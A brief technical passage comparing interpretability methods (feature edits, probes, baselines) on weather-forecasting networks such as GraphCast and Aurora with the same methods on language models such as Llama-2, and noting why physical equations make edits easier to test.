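The biggest advantage of weather networks over language models is that edits to them are easier to test. After changing one feature in GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette could check pressure and wind at thousands of points against an equation. A language model outputs text, which may not mention pressure. Researchers can ask the model for each quantity separately, but a wrong number would not necessarily mean that its internal representation is wrong.

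Other difficulties are the same for both kinds of network. A probe on Aurora can succeed by reading the land–sea map in the model's input, just as a probe on Llama-2 can succeed by reading word associations, so both need baselines that bypass the network. Seasonal and geographic patterns make many properties hard to separate, whether the data are words or temperatures. An edit can push activations outside their normal range, and later layers can hide its effect. The equations of physics make an impossible forecast easy to recognise, but they don't show which part of the network kept a plausible forecast physically consistent.
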